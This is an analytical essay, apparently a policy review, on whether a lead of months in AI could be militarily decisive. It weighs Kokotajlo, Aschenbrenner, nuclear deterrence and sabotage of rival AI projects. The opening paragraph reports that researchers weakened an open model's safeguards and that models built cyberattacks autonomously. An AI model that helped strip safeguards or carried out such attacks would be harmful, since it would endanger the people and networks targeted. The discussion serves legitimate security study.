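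A rival can still develop the ability by itself. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests on the Chrome benchmark, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had counted Mythos Preview among the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and the two models were only about four months apart. This is one benchmark, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But once Z.ai had published the weights, restrictions on Mythos Preview could no longer keep that level of skill from others. Anthropic's researchers also found that they could weaken GLM-5.3's safeguards without losing most of its other abilities.

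### Whether armies can use it

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than a weapon. If armies want much the same software as companies do, he argues, it will spread quickly and early adopters will gain little. His example is image recognition, which can tag holiday photographs or video from a military drone. If the most important military uses come out of military research instead, rivals will find them harder to copy and the leader's advantage will last longer. He adds that the cost of computing could limit the best systems to the richest states.

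Horowitz was writing about systems that do one task each. Today one general model can write a company's software and break into its network, which strengthens his case for fast spread in tasks that resemble office work or programming. His case for slow spread still looks right where the training data are secret. For example, a model that recognises submarines by sound needs recordings that navies do not share.

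Michael Horowitz's adoption capacity theory implies that few states will train leading AI models, because training takes a great deal of money. Using a published model takes little money but a lot of reorganisation, which in his theory favours new or flexible forces over old ones.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about purchases. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, and that December it opened a website offering chatbots to its roughly three million staff. In China the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model in February 2025. These cases show that both armed forces can get the software, but they are little evidence of whether either fights differently because of it. Britain had the first aircraft carriers but lost its lead in using them to the United States and Japan.

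Pruet and his co-authors at OpenAI interviewed senior national security officials and experts, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said the technology's military effect depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an army that can't to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. Another interviewee blamed a "visceral belief gap", meaning officers who have never used the technology don't feel its importance, however much they read about it. These are opinions collected by a company that sells AI to governments, but they match the history of carriers and tanks.

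Danzig's point is weaker where AI does a whole job without much help. In AISI's simulated attack, the models worked through the network by themselves. A government could attack a rival this way with a few dozen people and some rented computers, without changing how its army recruits, trains or fights. A copied model would therefore be useful soonest in hacking. A leader would also have the least time there to use its head start, and a few months may not be enough to be of any use.

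## Could a lead of months in AI be decisive?

The best open AI models trail the best commercial ones by two to eight months. Some writers think a lead that long could let one state dominate all the others. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading state could reassure its rivals, adds that the leader must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

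A monopoly in AI is decisive only if the leader can turn its AI into working weapons or attacks, produce enough of them and use them before a rival catches up. The United States, for comparison, had very few bombs for most of its atomic monopoly.

### A shorter lead in a faster world

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to work out how long a lead would have to be. In a soft takeoff, AI improves continuously and many projects share the progress. Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

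Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He thinks Germany in 1939, for example, would have beaten every country of 1910 combined. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he reasons, a three-year lead would be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times faster. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain such a lead at 30 per cent or more.

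Some of his history is imprecise. He writes that a single ship of a new type, such as Dreadnought, could have defeated the combined fleets of the old type, but American officers rated such a ship as worth three older ones. However, there were several such steps in thirty years, so the larger claim could still be right.

He expected the leading companies to stop sharing their discoveries. He thought leaks would not speed up as much as research, because spies would still have to win over people in companies and governments. He imagined the lead narrowing to six months and compared that to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own conversion gives 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches 30 years.

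### The mistake

Kokotajlo later found a more serious error himself, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in withheld ideas with a lead measured in time. The two are related by a simple formula:

lead in years = withheld ideas ÷ ideas discovered per year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone gains 120 ideas a year and the leader has 360 ideas that nobody else has. The lead is 360 ÷ 120, or three years. If everyone then gains ideas ten times faster and the leader still has 360 extra ideas, the lead is 360 ÷ 1,200, or 0.3 years, a little under four months.

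The speed-up has also cut the lead that the leader needs from 30 years to three, so the leader still has a tenth of what it needs. To keep a three-year lead at the new pace, it would have to withhold 3,600 ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have taken at the old pace. Faster progress therefore doesn't by itself bring a decisive lead any closer.

The result changes if the leader makes most of the progress itself. Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If a strong wind supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration to both cars, the first car gains only a little distance and most of its three-second lead disappears.

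The next table quantifies this. The leader advances by 1,200 ideas a year, and both sides can use any ideas the leader doesn't withhold. The rival makes private discoveries at a tenth of the leader's rate because its research has not yet sped up.

| Share of its progress that the leader makes and withholds | Ideas ahead after three years | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 4 months |
| 10% | 684 | 7 months |
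| 30% | 1,332 | 13 months |
| All | 3,600 | 3 years |

Only a leader that withholds everything reaches 3,600. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive lead, but he gives no calculation. In this model, such a company gets a little over a third of the way in three years, although its share of the research might grow.

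If the leader makes all its own progress and the rival has to repeat every step, the lead stays the same length, but each month of it represents more progress as research speeds up. With a 90-fold speed-up, a four-month lead equals 30 years of progress at the old pace. To equal the same 30 years, an eight-month lead needs a 45-fold speed-up and a two-month lead needs a 180-fold one, which is well beyond Christiano's range. On these assumptions, a lead of months could be decisive, but only if research accelerates enormously and almost nothing leaks.

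One commenter defended part of the original argument. If spies still took as long to steal an idea as they do now, a rival that relied on them would stay, say, six months behind however fast progress became, and a six-month lead would be worth more as progress sped up. Kokotajlo agreed that this probably makes a decisive lead more likely than in past accelerations, but he wasn't sure that it outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads.

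### The case that months could be enough

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief in a decisive lead the "dominance doctrine". It holds that AI will take over AI research, so even a small lead will keep growing, and that the leader will turn that lead into weapons that can cheaply neutralise everyone else's.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. He puts that lead at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of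 military progress into less than a decade. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough, because they might separate human-level systems from far better ones.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what such a lead does to an army without nuclear weapons, but poor evidence about whether it could disarm a nuclear power. American aircrews may not have destroyed any of Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and an attacker trying to disarm Russia or China would have to find nearly all of theirs.

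In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. They write that even if this made AI development only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Tenfold is a cautious figure for the equivalent of a million researchers, but it would make a four-month lead worth only a little over three years of progress at the earlier pace. For a lead of months to be decisive on their argument, the speed-up would have to be much larger. They also distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others without neutralising their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can neutralise those weapons too. A state could get the first much more easily, perhaps with an AI-built cyberweapon.

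*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that a state far enough ahead could also interfere with its rivals' AI development. This might be the quickest way to extend a lead of a few months, because hacking a rival's computers doesn't require building new factories.

### Nuclear weapons

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must be extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and must undermine the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

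Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the second condition depends on cost. An attacker has to stop the defender from launching on warning, find all its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos and shoot down any missiles that survive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender can add missiles more cheaply than the attacker can stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the attacker has the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

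Pimpale's own evidence points to a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from production and suppliers. Pimpale argues that much of what suppliers charge also pays for research and testing, which is plausible for satellite parts but less so for rocket fuel and metal.

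Pimpale's plan also needs radar satellites over every ocean, underwater drones to follow submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival would have years to notice and respond. He therefore makes a case that a lead of years in AI could be decisive, but gives little support to the idea that months are enough.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two security researchers, argues that even a nearly perfect first strike would be a disaster. If China has about 600 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 30, and a defence that stopped nine in ten of those would let three through.

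How sure would a leader have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys every weapon, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is ignored, victory must be worth 100 to justify an attack when π is 50 per cent, but only about 5 when π is 95 per cent. A very confident leader might therefore attack even if victory were worth only about a twentieth of the damage from retaliation. No leader could test the strike beforehand, though, so that confidence would have to rest on simulations. The same paper assumes that the first state to build human-level AI dominates the rest completely, which is the point in dispute.

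The interviewees told Rodriguez that a very fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals had time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that weapons improved slowly enough during the Cold War for each side to protect its means of retaliating.

### Factories and experiments

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that military strength depends largely on the number of weapons, and that robotics has progressed slowly. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve this problem, but the first factories would take time to build. Even Dreadnought, a single ship built in an existing dockyard, took 14 months.

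*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats research as a search through possible solutions. If the remaining problems are easy, even random guessing solves them quickly, and in one scenario superior intelligence makes the work only 1.8 times faster. Intelligence helps much more when the problems are hard and the evidence is noisy, but researchers in the physical world then have to wait for slow experiments. The paper makes an exception for digital work, where tests are quick.

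Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a military with older technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that some states have systems for launching a retaliatory strike even if an attacker disables their command networks.

### Theft and sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any leader can get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. AI may improve in many small steps, so a one-step lead would not be decisive, though a fifteen-step lead might be. Rivals can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level stops the best-resourced governments. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could easily steal American secrets, and thinks that someone could explain the key ideas in a one-hour call. He concludes that the companies must lock down their work.

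Katzke and Futerman think that better security creates a new problem, because rivals who can no longer keep pace by spying on the project may attack it before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such attacks, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to a strategic monopoly would first try to corrupt its training runs, then attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally might fire missiles at it. Putting the computers deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long.

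Sabotage may be an unreliable way to stop AI progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that are easiest to hit, so attacks would probably only slow progress. On ChinaTalk, Horowitz said that a surprise attack over AI makes sense only if human-level AI is a finish line, coming second is worthless, and the attacker can see exactly what to hit and when. He doubts all three conditions, and thinks that a government unsure of any of them would rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power.

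### Whether to race

The size of the advantage also affects whether states should race for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute these payoffs to advocates of racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if nobody races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. Racing is then the best choice whatever the rival does. In their own version, they change the 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and the 4 to 3 because a decisive lead is doubtful. With these changes, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. Only the order of the numbers matters, and someone who trusted Aschenbrenner's argument could restore the 4.

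Katzke and Futerman grant that the advantage is decisive but reach a similar conclusion, because a decisive advantage would also make a race more dangerous. In their game, both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, taken from expert surveys. Whether states race or pause depends on that risk, the gap between them and the size of the winner's advantage. Pausing can be in a state's own interest, unless it fears a rival's victory more than the catastrophe.

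Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that belief in a decisive lead can be dangerous even if such a lead is impossible, because a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might fire first in a crisis. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures, and others who think that spies would make any lead short-lived. They also argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

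### Which premises history can test

| Premise | What past cases can show |
|---|---|
| A lead of decades wins wars | Iraq in 1991 supports it, but nobody has tested it against a nuclear power |
| Faster progress shortens the lead needed | Almost nothing: Kokotajlo hoped for data on this but had none |
| Weapons take years to build in numbers | Strong support, but always with human workers |
| Rivals copy or steal in time | Often, though some took decades |
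| Rivals sabotage a dangerous project | Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, but no known case between nuclear powers |
| A state with a decisive lead uses it | One doubtful case, the American atomic monopoly |
| AI research feeds on itself, so a small lead grows | No precedent |

The last premise matters most, because without it a lead of a few months in AI gives only a few months' advantage. Leads have widened before, as the American lead in nuclear weapons did after 1949, but that happened because the United States built more bombs, not because existing bombs helped design better ones.

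AI companies may soon provide some evidence on this premise. If leaders that automate their research start to pull away, the lag between their models and those behind them should lengthen. Epoch AI's estimate of this lag has risen slightly so far, but the rise is well within the margin of error. Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret, because export controls and defences against distillation would also lengthen the lag.
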